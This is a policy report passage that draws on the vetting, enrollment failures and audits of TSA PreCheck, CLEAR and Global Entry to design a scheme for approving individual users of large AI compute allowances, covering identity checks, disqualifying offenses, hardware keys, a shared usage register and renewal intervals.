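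In July 2022 a man joined CLEAR with someone else's ID. CLEAR's technology detected the discrepancy, but an employee let him through anyway, according to Travel Weekly's *TSA plans to require Clear members show ID at the airport*. TSA officers later found ammunition in his bag.

CBS News' *TSA probes Clear after it let through a passenger carrying ammo* repeats Bloomberg's findings that CLEAR had enrolled some members with photographs showing only a chin, a shoulder or the top of a head, and that employees had to resolve the cases its facial recognition system flagged. TSA questioned nearly 49,000 customers whose photos did not match their IDs, according to Travel Market Report's *TSA Pushed to Screen CLEAR Members After Man Used False Identity*. CLEAR replied that this was less than 1 percent of its users and that at least two employees had checked each ID by hand. TSA considered that manual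 process prone to error.

Two more failures followed in January and March 2023. CLEAR employees escorted two people who had not shown ID or were not members, one of whom used a boarding pass found in the garbage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers raise airport security concerns after breaches involving private company*. Neither person boarded a plane.

In December 2022, after the first breach, the leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee, Thompson and Katko (2022), asked TSA to start verifying every passenger's identity itself immediately. They also asked how the problems would affect CLEAR's planned role in PreCheck.

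TSA moved more slowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that it increased random ID checks of CLEAR members after the July 2022 incident and again in July 2023. In June 2023, TSA had demanded that its own officers check every member's ID, but in August it settled for a smaller share. The Points Guy quoted a TSA spokesperson as saying that everyone in the program would eventually have to present ID to TSA's scanners, on a timeline "to be determined." Checking every member's ID would have taken away much of what CLEAR's customers were paying for.

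CLEAR (2023) blamed the July 2022 incident on "a single human error" and maintained that its technology had worked. It ended the practice behind the mistake and re-enrolled the customers who had joined that way. In CBS News' *TSA is making plans to require CLEAR users to show IDs*, the company added that two employees had violated its protocols. It fired them and retrained others. Travel Weekly's *Clear will upgrade to facial recognition for airport security* reports that the company later announced a system that checks identity documents with the authority that issued them.

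CLEAR's explanation isn't very reassuring, because if the technology flagged the man and an employee could overrule it, the process still depended on that employee. Designers of an enrollment system for compute should assume that busy staff will sometimes accept a bad match, and send flagged cases to someone who doesn't have a customer waiting.

### What the government's decision can and can't fix

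Because TSA decides whom to approve and does not refund applicants it rejects, an enrollment provider normally gains nothing from getting a particular person approved. But its income depends on how many people it enrolls, so it has a reason to accept every applicant, process applications quickly and avoid hard questions about documents.

Leaving the decision to the government deals with only part of this conflict. It stops the company from approving a risky customer, but the government still decides from a file that the company put together.

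TSA's decision is a strong safeguard against people the authorities already know by their fingerprints, but much weaker against other impostors. Someone with a serious criminal record who applies under a stolen identity will probably fail, because the FBI can match their fingerprints to the record whatever name they give. If they have no record, their fingerprints match nothing, and the checks on the stolen name cover an innocent person's history. The identity check at enrollment may then be the only safeguard that could stop them.

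This matters more for compute. A developer planning to misuse a model may well have a clean record, and one working for a foreign government could have expertly forged papers. The agency should verify passports and licenses with their issuers and regularly send testers with false documents to the enrollment counters. It could also withhold the company's payment for defective files. TSA can already refuse to complete an assessment when a provider has enrolled someone with invalid documents, and it may refund the applicant.

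### Choices for a compute scheme

PreCheck needs a large enrollment network to handle the roughly three million new applicants expected each year. A scheme for individual compute users would have far fewer. If 10,000 people applied each year, which is a guess and could be too high, PreCheck's locations would average about eight of these applicants each per year, so a separate network for compute makes no sense.

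Global Entry-style interviews would also be affordable at this scale. At half an hour each, 10,000 interviews would take 5,000 hours, or about three officers working full-time for a year. The government could pay for access to existing enrollment centers, where staff would check documents and take fingerprints, and have its own officers conduct the interviews by video. An officer who understands AI could ask what the applicant plans to train and why that requires so many chips, which a clerk at an airport kiosk could not reasonably do.

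One enrollment company would be enough at first, provided the government could replace it. PreCheck's record is a reason to include terms for replacing the company in the first contract, with government ownership of the records and the technical specification, so that a successor doesn't need three years to start.

The government should also hold the master copy of the data. In PreCheck, a member can renew with any of the three companies, and TSA sends the existing data to the new one. Registered Traveler's companies kept their own databases, which became assets in a bankruptcy. An enrollment company for compute should delete its copy soon after sending the file. The same rule should cover abandoned applications, which made up most of the records on the missing laptop. The company's contract should say that applicants' data can't go to creditors or a buyer. If the scheme shuts down, the government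 should delete the records by a date applicants were told when they signed up.

Whether to allow marketing is a harder choice, because it can bring in applicants. PreCheck providers may use personal data for promotions if the applicant explicitly consents, and they may bundle enrollment with other products. Before CLEAR began enrolling people, TSA told The Points Guy that applicants could choose to share their email address, ZIP code and phone number with CLEAR's private membership program. TSA said the two programs would share nothing else and that staff would take the applications on separate devices.

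For compute, even applicants' contact details would be valuable, because they identify people who are about to spend a lot of money on chips. Project descriptions could reveal a startup's plans to its competitors. The scheme gains little from marketing, since it has so few applicants and they have a strong reason to apply anyway. A flat ban on using applicants' data for marketing therefore seems better than a consent box that most people will tick without reading.

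Approvals should work with every compute provider. Under Registered Traveler, each company issued its own cards, so airports and companies had to agree on a 158-page technical standard and build a central database to achieve something similar. PreCheck is simpler because TSA issues each member's number, and the member keeps it when switching enrollment companies. A government-issued number would likewise keep compute users from being tied to the company that enrolled them.

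The remaining choice is whether a compute provider may enroll its own customers. Egan and Heim would have the provider check customers itself, which is convenient because it already has their payment details and account history. An independent company could do the identity checks instead, as Persona does for OpenAI.

An independent company is a safer choice than a compute provider for enrolling applicants, because a compute provider stands to gain far more from each one. A PreCheck enrollment provider gets part of a fee that averages about $80, while a compute provider could gain a rental worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its sales team would therefore have a strong incentive to help a promising customer get past missing paperwork. The compute provider would also see the plans of applicants who might later rent from a competitor.

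Compute providers could still help applicants fill in forms and, with the customer's permission, pass along account records, as long as someone else confirmed the applicant's identity and the government decided whether to approve the application. If a government let providers enroll customers themselves, perhaps to get a scheme started quickly, it should re-interview a random sample and suspend any provider whose files proved unreliable. TSA's retreat over CLEAR suggests that suspending a company is hard once its customers depend on the service, so the rule would have to be in force before the first enrollment.

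## Checking records and deciding who is approved

After the enrollment provider sends an applicant's file, TSA compares it with government records and decides whether to approve it. TSA refuses well under 1 percent of PreCheck applicants, nearly always because of a criminal offense. Global Entry officers search more records and have more freedom to refuse applicants. Both programs screen for people who might be dangerous on a plane or at a border, so a compute scheme that copied their criteria would mostly check for the wrong things.

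### TSA's security threat assessment

An automated system checks the applicant's details against government records, and staff called adjudicators review the results. GAO's *Trusted Traveler Programs* lists the sources. The FBI's National Crime Information Center has open warrants and other criminal records. Intelligence comes from a TSA system and the terrorist watchlist. Enforcement records show whether the applicant has broken transportation security rules, for instance by threatening a flight crew.

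The applicant's fingerprints go through two more systems. The FBI's Next Generation Identification system checks them against criminal records, and IDENT, a Homeland Security database, checks them against criminal, immigration and intelligence information. A fingerprint search is less likely than a name search to confuse two people who share a name.

TSA also checks citizenship and immigration status. It consults a database run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services for permanent residents and for citizens who show a naturalization certificate.

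If the search turns up a possible match to the watchlist or another intelligence database, TSA's intelligence office investigates before the adjudicators decide. A criminal record may show that state police arrested someone for a disqualifying offense but not whether a court convicted them. When the outcome is missing, adjudicators search court databases and LexisNexis, a commercial service. If they find nothing, the applicant has to produce the court papers, because TSA generally doesn't request them from state or local authorities.

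### The offenses that disqualify an applicant

TSA's *Disqualifying Offenses and Other Factors* has 28 entries for criminal offenses, of which 12 disqualify a person for life and 16 for a limited time. A guilty plea, a no-contest plea, or a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity counts as much as a conviction at trial.

| Ground for refusal | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
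| Permanent offenses | Felonies including espionage, sedition, treason, terrorism, murder, explosives crimes, bomb threats and improper transport of hazardous materials | For life |
| Temporary offenses | Felonies including weapons crimes, fraud, bribery, extortion, smuggling, immigration violations, drug distribution, arson, kidnapping, rape, robbery and voluntary manslaughter | Until seven years after conviction and five years after release from prison, whichever is later |
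| Pending cases | A warrant or indictment for any felony on either list | Until the authorities withdraw the warrant or dismiss the indictment |
| Mental illness | An official finding that the person is dangerous or can't manage their own affairs, a finding of incompetence to stand trial, an insanity verdict, or involuntary psychiatric commitment | No stated limit |

An applicant with a temporary offense has to meet both time limits. Someone convicted of fraud in 2016 and released from prison in 2023 passed the seven-year mark that year, but can't qualify until 2028, five years after release.

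TSA can also refuse people whom the lists don't cover. It may do so because of extensive convictions, a serious crime that isn't listed, more than 365 consecutive days in prison, or "any other information relevant to determining applicant eligibility."

The questions about mental illness are the most intrusive part of the application. TSA defends them as critical to judging whether someone is low risk and says it has long asked transportation workers the same questions. That history shows the practice is consistent, but it doesn't show that a hospital commitment 20 years ago predicts the risk a passenger poses today.

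Much of the offense list also comes from transportation work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applied the same seven- and five-year limits to port workers two years before the PreCheck application program opened. But according to the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *TWIC, HME and TSA*, port workers and drivers who carry hazardous materials can request waivers for some of the permanently disqualifying offenses, while PreCheck applicants can't. The difference makes sense because a port worker without a credential may lose a job. Compute applicants should also be able to request waivers if a refusal would keep them from their work.

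### Global Entry's wider discretion

CBP can refuse an applicant without finding a listed offense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), it decides "at its sole discretion" whether an applicant is a potential risk for terrorism or crime or is "otherwise not a low-risk traveler." It can also refuse applicants because they can't satisfy it that they are low risk, which puts the burden of proof on them.

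The other grounds for refusal are also broad. CBP may refuse anyone who has ever been arrested, in any country, even without a conviction. It may also refuse people who are under investigation, who have broken customs, immigration or agriculture rules in any country, or who once needed a waiver to enter the United States. A traveler who failed to declare meat at customs could therefore be refused Global Entry and still qualify for PreCheck.

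In practice CBP has applied an internal rule called the Strict Standard. It allows one misdemeanor conviction more than ten years old, provided the offense didn't involve drugs, weapons, pornography, smuggling, trafficking or currency reporting.

Before the interview, CBP officers search the databases and give promising applicants conditional approval. At the interview, another officer confirms the person's identity, takes fingerprints and asks about anything the search left unresolved. CBP makes its final decision once the fingerprint results are in.

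Under the 2025 arrangement for reusing PreCheck fingerprints, the applicant enters their Known Traveler Number, and CBP checks it against IDENT, then uses the stored prints to request the applicant's criminal history from the FBI. CBP still vets the applicant itself. TSA, however, relies on CBP's decisions and gives Global Entry members expedited screening without assessing them again. This is reasonable because CBP's standard is stricter than TSA's.

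### A convicted felon in the PreCheck lane

On June 29, 2014, a TSA officer recognized a passenger from news coverage as a former member of a domestic terrorist group. The passenger had served years in prison for crimes that included murder and explosives offenses, and was carrying a boarding pass marked for PreCheck. The officer told a supervisor, who said to take no further action, and the passenger went through the PreCheck lane.

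The officer, or someone else at TSA, reported this as a whistleblower, and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA and CBP, investigated. DHS OIG's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015) found that the passenger had never applied to PreCheck. Those convictions would have made an applicant ineligible. The passenger had qualified through Secure Flight, the system that checks every passenger's details before a flight. In October 2013, TSA had added automated risk rules to Secure Flight that gave PreCheck screening to some people who had never enrolled.

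The inspector general wanted TSA to limit PreCheck to members of groups it knew and trusted. TSA refused, arguing that intelligence or law enforcement agencies would have put this passenger on a watchlist if they had considered the passenger a threat to aviation. The inspector general replied that not being on a watchlist doesn't make someone low risk. That is surely right, since TSA's own criteria would have barred this passenger for life.

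TSA accepted a second recommendation, to make clear when officers may send a PreCheck passenger to the ordinary line. It had already issued guidance in November 2014 and promised to review its written procedures. The larger dispute, over the risk rules, continued. Roth (2015), the inspector general, was still criticizing them in testimony to Congress in November 2015. In 2018 Congress took his side and restricted PreCheck lanes to members of trusted traveler programs, starting 18 months later, according to the U.S. Travel Association's *FAA Reauthorization Act 2018*. One exception covers people who travel with a member and whom TSA considers low risk because of their age.

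The case is therefore evidence about a way to bypass the application process, not about how well TSA checks records. A compute scheme could easily develop the same weakness, since providers might ask to exempt customers who have paid their bills for years or whom an algorithm rates as safe. Each exemption would need its own justification, because exempt customers would never be vetted.

### Global Entry approvals that broke CBP's rules

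The second audit, DHS OIG's *CBP's Global Entry Program Is Vulnerable to Exploitation* (2019), did find mistakes in the vetting. Auditors drew a random sample from the 663,936 members whom CBP had approved in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 even though its searches had shown a "potential match" to a troubling record. They checked each file against CBP's rules and found that four members in the sample should not have been approved.

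The public version omits the sample's exact size, but it was at least 272. The error rate was therefore at most about 1.5 percent, which would mean up to roughly 9,800 ineligible members in the whole group, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on four cases.

One of the four had applied with a passport on record as lost or stolen. A vetting officer marked the match as irrelevant, so nobody asked about it at the interview. The second had a possible connection to a Homeland Security investigation, but the vetting officer didn't tell the interviewer what to ask. The third had several misdemeanors, but an officer had excused only two of them. The fourth had a 2010 drug violation, and the interviewer approved the application without getting the court documents that CBP's rules required.

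In each case the databases had produced a warning and an officer mishandled it. The auditors were unlikely to find any other kind of error, because they sampled only people with a potential match. The error rate they found does not cover dangerous applicants on whom the government had no record.

CBP's quality control was weak. Its vetting center was supposed to review 20 completed applications every month, but it fell short in 16 of 24 months, including 12 in which it reviewed none. When CBP inspected its enrollment centers, it asked mainly about customer service, such as whether applicants could get timely appointments.

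The auditors also found that a person might get through Global Entry without being approved. At nine airports, officers let 231 members through without properly checking the receipts that Global Entry machines printed at the time. In earlier covert tests, CBP testers had entered the country with fake receipts in 2 of 11 attempts.

CBP revoked three of the four memberships but thought the person with the possible link to an investigation should keep theirs. It accepted all six of the audit's recommendations, promising better training, clearer instructions for classifying matches, and regular reviews by supervisors, with deadlines in 2019 and early 2020, but it rejected the conclusion that Global Entry was vulnerable. Medill's *Watchdog agency finds security gaps in Global Entry screening program* (2019) quotes CBP's reply that none of the members had links to national security concerns and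 that half of them qualified for reinstatement. If so, some of CBP's rules were stricter than it thought the risk required.

### Which records would say anything about misuse of compute

The travel programs can draw on decades of experience with hijackers and smugglers. Hardly anyone has gone to prison for training a dangerous AI model, so people vetting compute users have no group of past offenders to teach them what to look for. The assessment of five possible criteria below is therefore inference.

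**Criminal record.** A conviction for hacking, identity theft or violating export controls would be a good reason to look more closely at someone who wants a few hundred AI chips. TSA's list is poorly suited to finding such people. It has no entry for hacking, though its fraud entry would cover some hackers. It would also turn away someone who sold drugs six years ago. Global Entry's rule on arrests would be worse, since it could exclude people who were never convicted.

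A compute scheme should have its own short list of disqualifying offenses, which could include computer intrusion, identity fraud, theft of trade secrets, export-control and sanctions violations, terrorism, and crimes involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Disqualification should expire for all but the most serious offenses. The scheme should leave out the mental illness questions, because they would shut people out of their work and discourage some from seeking treatment, while revealing very little about what applicants would do with a computer.

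The government is best able to check criminal records because it can search by fingerprint. The background checks that private companies can buy usually rely on names and whatever court records are available. Congress's 2018 law on PreCheck enrollment provides for vetting "by means other than biometrics, such as a risk assessment," if the Secretary of Homeland Security evaluates and certifies the method. Government certification would also be a sensible minimum for any private check on compute users.

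**Sanctions and watchlists.** The government publishes its sanctions lists, so a provider can search them itself, and US law already bars US companies from doing business with most people on them. Mistakes mostly affect people who share a name with someone listed. Checking a date of birth and passport number resolves most of these cases.

The terrorist watchlist is secret, so the government would have to search it. Even TSA has struggled to get all of it. The inspector general found 73 airport workers with possible terrorism ties who had passed TSA's checks (Los Angeles Times, *73 airport workers with possible terrorism ties passed TSA background checks*, 2015). *TSA Can Improve Aviation Worker Vetting* (DHS OIG, 2015) then recommended that TSA request more watchlist data. Searching the watchlist is cheap and worth doing, but it finds only people an agency already suspects, usually of something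 unrelated to AI.

A provider can use an applicant's nationality to work out which export rules apply. Nationality may also be weak evidence of whether a foreign government could pressure the applicant, but it is almost no evidence of what the applicant intends to do. Refusing all Chinese or Iranian citizens would exclude many researchers at American universities, and a foreign intelligence service could still recruit an American. The government can confirm citizenship from its own databases, but a company mostly has to trust the passport an applicant presents. A compute scheme should use nationality where the law requires it and not treat it as evidence of bad intent.

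Some travel programs already consider applicants' professional standing. FAST, the program for truck drivers crossing the Canadian and Mexican borders, requires a commercial driver's license and proof of employment with a trucking company. The US business travel card for the Asia-Pacific region is for "bona fide" business people and excludes journalists, musicians and professional athletes.

AI developers have no equivalent license. An applicant could offer a letter from an employer, published papers or a history of public code, and a company or the government could check these with a few emails. Such records would show that the person has a plausible use for the compute and perhaps a reputation to lose. But requiring them would exclude many of the founders and independent researchers who most need individual approval, along with anyone self-taught or between jobs. Professional standing should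 count in an applicant's favor but not be required.

**Stated purpose.** What the applicant plans to do is closest to what the scheme needs to know, and also the easiest thing to lie about. Still, a lie has to fit the size of the order. Suppose someone says they want to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

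or about 30 hours on a single H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed. If the same person asks for 500 of these chips for a month, they are requesting about 12,000 times as much. Repeated experiments might explain a factor of ten or even a hundred, but not that.

An interviewer who knows the subject could catch this in minutes. A well-prepared liar would still pass, and an honest researcher whose plans are vague might not, so a weak answer should lead to more questions or a smaller allowance before refusal. Compute providers have the expertise to judge a project, but they also want the sale, so the government should decide, using engineers on its staff or on loan. A written statement is also useful because, if it proves false, the government has a clear ground for withdrawing approval later.

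### Developers whose records are abroad

PreCheck avoids most of the difficulty with foreign records by excluding most foreigners. Global Entry accepts foreign citizens mainly through arrangements with their governments. As of January 2024, it was open to citizens of 14 foreign countries and territories, including Germany, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not China. Canadians get its benefits through NEXUS.

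US agencies hold some information about foreigners, and CBP's searches have covered visa files, records of foreign students, and Interpol notices about wanted people. These searches would show that an Indian student in Boston had overstayed a visa, but they might well miss a fraud conviction in Mumbai. A search may find nothing on a foreign applicant simply because nobody sent US agencies the record.

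One solution is for two countries to vet each applicant, as the United States and Canada do for NEXUS. Canada can block anyone who fails its check, and the United States makes its own decision about anyone Canada passes. Allied governments could do the same for compute, each searching its own criminal records and sharing only a pass or a fail. A shared scheme would also make it harder for a person refused in one country to rent the chips in another.

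This works badly when the applicant's own government is part of the danger. A clean police certificate from Beijing wouldn't show whether someone works for the Chinese state. A hostile government could also invent a charge against a dissident, and the charge could count against the dissident under Global Entry's rule on investigations "in any country." A compute scheme should look at the evidence behind a foreign charge before acting on it. Where it can't get reliable records, it could offer a lower limit and ask for more evidence at the interview, such as references from people it can reach.

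### Rules for the people who decide

PreCheck's fixed list is predictable, and a refused applicant can see what to dispute. CBP's discretion can deal with risks that nobody thought to list, which matters for a technology that changes this quickly. But it also relies more on individual officers' judgment, which the 2019 audit shows can fail even when the warning is on the screen.

A compute scheme would need some discretion, because no list could cover every purpose an applicant might state. It could limit the harm from that discretion by refusing people automatically only for a sanctions match or a listed offense, and by requiring written reasons for every other refusal. Officers who dismiss a warning should have to explain why in writing, and a second officer should review the explanation. The government could afford this with perhaps 10,000 applicants a year. An outside auditor should then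 recheck a random sample that includes applicants with no warnings, since CBP's auditors never looked at those.

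## Tying an approval to its holder and renewing it

Careful vetting achieves little if someone else can use the approval. Airports can prevent this fairly easily because members have to appear in person. A compute user can log in from anywhere and leave software running for weeks, so a compute scheme would need other ways to tie an approval to the person who earned it. It would probably also need to review approvals more often than TSA does.

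### From the booking to the checkpoint

PreCheck members enter a Known Traveler Number when they book a flight. According to TSA, the number has nine or ten characters and typically begins with TT for members who enrolled through IDEMIA, TE for Telos or AC for CLEAR. Global Entry members enter the nine-digit number from their program.

The airline sends the number to the Department of Homeland Security with the passenger details that Secure Flight checks. The department then decides whether the passenger gets PreCheck on that trip, according to American Airlines' TSA PreCheck page. If everything matches, a PreCheck mark appears on the boarding pass. A mistyped birth date can keep the mark off and send a vetted traveler to the ordinary line. When the mark is missing, TSA tells members to check that their membership hasn't expired and confirm with the airline that their number, name and date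 of birth are correct.

The Known Traveler Number doesn't have to be secret, because a thief would still need to book in the member's name and get past the identity check at the airport. TSA might also pick the thief for random extra screening. The identity check is the weakest step, as the failures in CLEAR's lanes showed.

### Matching faces and adding a phone credential

In 2026 TSA expanded one way of strengthening the identity check and proposed another. The first, PreCheck Touchless ID, uses a camera at the checkpoint instead of a document. Software compares the traveler's face with a small group of stored images, such as passport photographs. A small group reduces the chance that the traveler resembles someone else in it.

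Members choose whether to take part. TSA requires participants to have a valid passport and carry physical ID as a backup, and it deletes their information 24 hours after the scheduled departure. The Points Guy reported in spring 2026 that the service had reached more than 60 airports. In June, Google connected its phone wallet to the service (Chandramouli, 2026, *Google Wallet makes TSA PreCheck Touchless ID available for more travelers*). AirlineGeeks' *TSA Adds Google Wallet Opt-In for PreCheck Touchless ID* reports that members can now opt in by sharing a digital ID and boarding pass from their phones.

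The second addition, MyTSA PreCheck ID, would put a credential on the member's phone. A June 3 notice in the Federal Register (2026) announced that TSA had sent the plan to the White House budget office for approval. The member would enter their name, date of birth and Known Traveler Number and take a selfie. TSA would confirm that the membership was active, compare the selfie with the member's enrollment or passport photo, and issue the credential if the two matched. It would then delete the selfie.

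In the 24 hours before a flight, the member would open the app and select the departure airport. TSA would check the membership again before the app displayed a QR code for the checkpoint. This second check may be the most useful part of the design for compute, because a canceled credential would stop working at its next use.

Face matching ties an approval to the member's body, so the member can't lend it to anyone. A phone credential can be lent along with the phone, although the selfie makes it hard to set up the credential in someone else's name. Neither method gives TSA much information about the member's movements that it doesn't already get from the airline.

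### Why a compute account is harder to tie to a person

A compute provider rarely sees its customers. They log in with a password, or their programs send an access key, a string of characters that identifies the account. Anyone who has the key can usually use the account.

A thief can rent chips in an approved developer's name. The developer can also share the account with a friend or resell access to strangers. An AI agent may rent chips on the developer's behalf, which could be legitimate. Even a developer who never lets anyone else log in can divide a large project among several providers.

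Scanning the user's face at login would stop many thieves. It would do much less to prevent sharing and resale, because the approved person could pass the scan and then let somebody else take over. At an airport, the person who passes the face scan is the one who boards the plane, but with compute, nothing physical connects the person who logs in to the work the chips do afterward.

### Hardware keys and approval of large orders

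A hardware key is a small device, often plugged into a USB port, that stores a cryptographic secret. When the user logs in, the provider sends the key a random challenge, which the key signs using the secret. The secret never leaves the device, so a criminal who has stolen only the password can't produce the signature. OpenAI has a rule about hardware keys for some of the users it vets.

A hardware key poses little privacy risk because it can create a separate credential for each provider, so two providers can't use it to discover that they share a customer. But its owner can hand it over as easily as a password. Software also tends to use access keys after the first login, and a thief who copies one may never need the hardware key.

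A scheme could partly address this by requiring the approved person to use the hardware key again for each large order. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes a working identity service that does something similar for AI agents. When an agent attempts a risky action, the service prompts a human to approve it with a credential stored on their own device. An agent can pass permissions to another agent but can't grant more than it has, and canceling one agent's permissions also cancels those of every agent below it.

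For compute, the developer might let an agent rent up to ten chips at a time but have to approve any larger order personally. A developer could still knowingly approve a stranger's order, but there would be a record of who approved it, which would make it harder for the developer to blame a hacker or a runaway program later.

### One credential for many providers

MacGuire's system is one model for a credential that many providers accept. A user collects proofs of identity, such as a government ID check or a company login, and chooses which of them each service receives. By default, a service has to prove that it controls its web domain before it gets any of them. This requirement would also help protect compute applicants from fake cloud companies set up to collect passports.

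MacGuire's system also gives each service a different identifier for the same user, so that services can't match their records. This protects privacy but makes split purchases harder to detect, because a developer who bought from five providers would look like five unrelated customers. To detect the split, someone has to be able to connect the five identifiers. If the agency that issues the credential does this, the providers still learn nothing about each other's customers, but the agency learns which providers each developer uses.

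Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, proposes a more ambitious reusable credential. It isn't about compute, but it fits the problem well because it separates what is known about a person from what a particular act requires. The person carries a record of confirmed facts, with the source and date of each confirmation. The source could be anything from the person's own word to a notary or public authority. Every service then publishes its requirements, and a request succeeds if

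the people and machines involved are an allowed combination, and each required fact has a strong enough source and a recent enough confirmation

A provider could ask for only an email address from someone renting one chip. For 100 chips, it might require a legal name confirmed by the government in the past five years and a project description reviewed in the past year. The same credential would work for both, and the person renting one chip would have to reveal only the email address in it.

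Kurz's rule on dates is especially relevant to renewal. A document that a notary certified eight months ago may be genuine but too old for a bank that requires certification within the past six months. A date of birth never changes, so an old confirmation of it can remain valid indefinitely. Kurz also bars a machine from acting unless a person or organization that can be sued is responsible for it.

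Kurz compares the design with three alternatives on six requirements and rates it "high" on all six. These ratings are weak evidence because Kurz chose the requirements and assessed the designs on paper. Nobody has built a reference version or run a pilot. Kurz leaves to future work whether people would seek out lenient sources, whether services would demand more than they need, and whether someone could link a person's separate disclosures. The design also depends on countries agreeing on which sources are equivalent, which could take many years.

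The rule also doesn't count the compute a person has already used, so a developer could meet the same requirements at five providers and get the full amount from each.

### Adding up one person's use

Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, about what 960 H100 chips perform in a month. A developer could rent 192 chips from one provider for a month, save the unfinished model, and continue training it with a different provider each month. After five months, the developer would have reached the limit, but each of the five providers would have recorded only about 2 × 10^23 operations.

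*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests recording the speed of a customer's cluster as well as the total operations, so that a provider can notice someone working fast enough to reach the limit even if they leave before reaching it. In this example, the provider would have to flag any cluster that could perform 10^24 operations in five months, including those of many customers who wanted 192 chips for a week and did not intend to continue elsewhere.

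A shared total would be more precise. Before starting a job, the provider would ask a central register to reserve part of the customer's allowance, much as a hotel puts a hold on a credit card. The register would return only a yes or no, without revealing where the rest of the allowance had gone. When the job ended, the register would release any unused amount. Reserving the allowance in advance would prevent two providers from both approving the last part of it.

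A compute register would reduce developers' privacy considerably. TSA can delete a Touchless ID record a day after the flight because it doesn't need to keep a running total. A compute register has to track each person's use for as long as the allowance lasts, so its operator would know how much every approved developer was computing and when. The operator could store only the total and discard the individual entries, but then a developer who disputed the total would have no way to find the mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep the entries until the end of the allowance period, plus a short time for disputes.

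The register would also omit compute from providers that don't take part, and it wouldn't show whether five approved friends were pooling their allowances. To detect pooling, a provider would need to know something about the work itself.

### Records of what the chips are doing

Providers already hold some of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* divides it into layers, beginning with customer details such as billing addresses, internet addresses and the language set on a device. Customers can fake many of these details, but would find it very difficult to alter billing records of how many chips they used and for how long. Many providers also track power use, network traffic and how much of each chip's capacity is in use.

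These records can reveal resale. Training a large model normally involves little contact with the outside internet, while serving a model to users involves a constant exchange of data. If a customer said they were training a model for their own research but their chips are handling thousands of outside connections, the provider has good reason to ask who is connecting.

Automatic sorting of workloads works fairly well in research settings. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, classifiers were 95 percent accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten model designs. But researchers mostly created such data by running the jobs themselves, and real customers' jobs are messier. Even a 5 percent error rate would mean about 500 mistakes in 10,000 jobs, far too many to send to the government. A customer who wants to hide a workload can also change how it runs, although that will probably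 slow it down.

Workload records are the most intrusive remedy. They could show when a startup began a big training run or released a product, and detailed measurements might reveal something about its data. Providers should therefore keep the records to themselves and examine them closely only for a specific reason, such as a mismatch with the stated project. Hardware keys are cheap and private enough to require of every approved user. The shared register is harder to justify, but without it or something similar, a personal limit applies separately at each provider and does little to restrict a person's total use.

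### What renewal adds to PreCheck

TSA expects members to renew about 2.2 million five-year PreCheck memberships in fiscal year 2026 and 4.2 million in 2028, by which time renewals will outnumber new enrollments. It estimates that 96.1 percent of renewing members will do so online, taking 1.8 minutes each. The rest will go to an enrollment location, either by choice or because they have to, for instance after changing their name.

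The member updates details such as their address and answers the eligibility questions again. TSA then carries out a new security threat assessment, mostly using data it already has. It may ask for a new photograph if the old one is at least ten years old.

Between renewals, TSA still learns of new criminal records through the FBI's Rap Back service. The FBI may keep members' fingerprints for this purpose as long as the members remain eligible, according to Biometric Update's *TSA moves to revise PreCheck biometric collection*. TSA says recurrent vetting also covers regulatory violations, immigration status and known ties to terrorism. A serious new record can therefore lead to revocation long before the membership expires.

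Because recurrent vetting continues between renewals, renewing adds little security. It does get fresh answers to questions that a fingerprint search can't settle, such as whether a court has found the member mentally incompetent. It also gives TSA a chance to find events that recurrent vetting missed, and it removes people who have died or lost interest. These benefits are modest, but members only have to spend two minutes on a form every five years.

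A compute agency would need to rely less on Rap Back than traveler programs do, and more on asking holders what has changed. Rap Back would still be worth having for the few offenses that matter, but most of the changes that would worry the agency don't involve an arrest. A developer may abandon the project they described, take money from a foreign investor or give three new colleagues access to the account, and the agency will learn of this only if it asks. It will also need to review whether the amount of compute it approved still makes sense.

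### How much further the same allowance might go

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, and then modeled a model's capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods used to train it. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average value of k, from three families of Meta's Llama models, was 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

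e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If this continued for five years, the length of a PreCheck membership, the same allowance would achieve 6^5, or 7,776, times as much. Someone approved for 10^24 operations in 2026 could use the unchanged approval in 2031 to do what would have taken almost 8 × 10^27 operations in 2026. That is nearly 80 times the general reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110.

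This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Ho and colleagues call their estimates "highly uncertain," mainly because the three Llama families gave very different values of k. The plausible range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, and errors in the yearly rate compound over five years. The rate may also depend on model size, but they didn't have enough data to test this. They measured general ability on benchmarks, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen, could fall faster or slower.

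Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the sixfold estimate but uses a factor of three in its own conservative calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses three, and warns that automating AI research could increase the rate. The table shows how many times further a fixed allowance would go at each rate.

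| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 6 times | 6 | 36 | 7,776 |

Even the lowest rate makes a five-year allowance look unwise. Suppose the agency is willing to let an allowance become ten times more powerful before reviewing it. The time it can wait, in years, is

log(10) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

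which gives about 15 months at the sixfold rate, 25 months at three and 40 months at two. A yearly review would be soon enough in all three cases.

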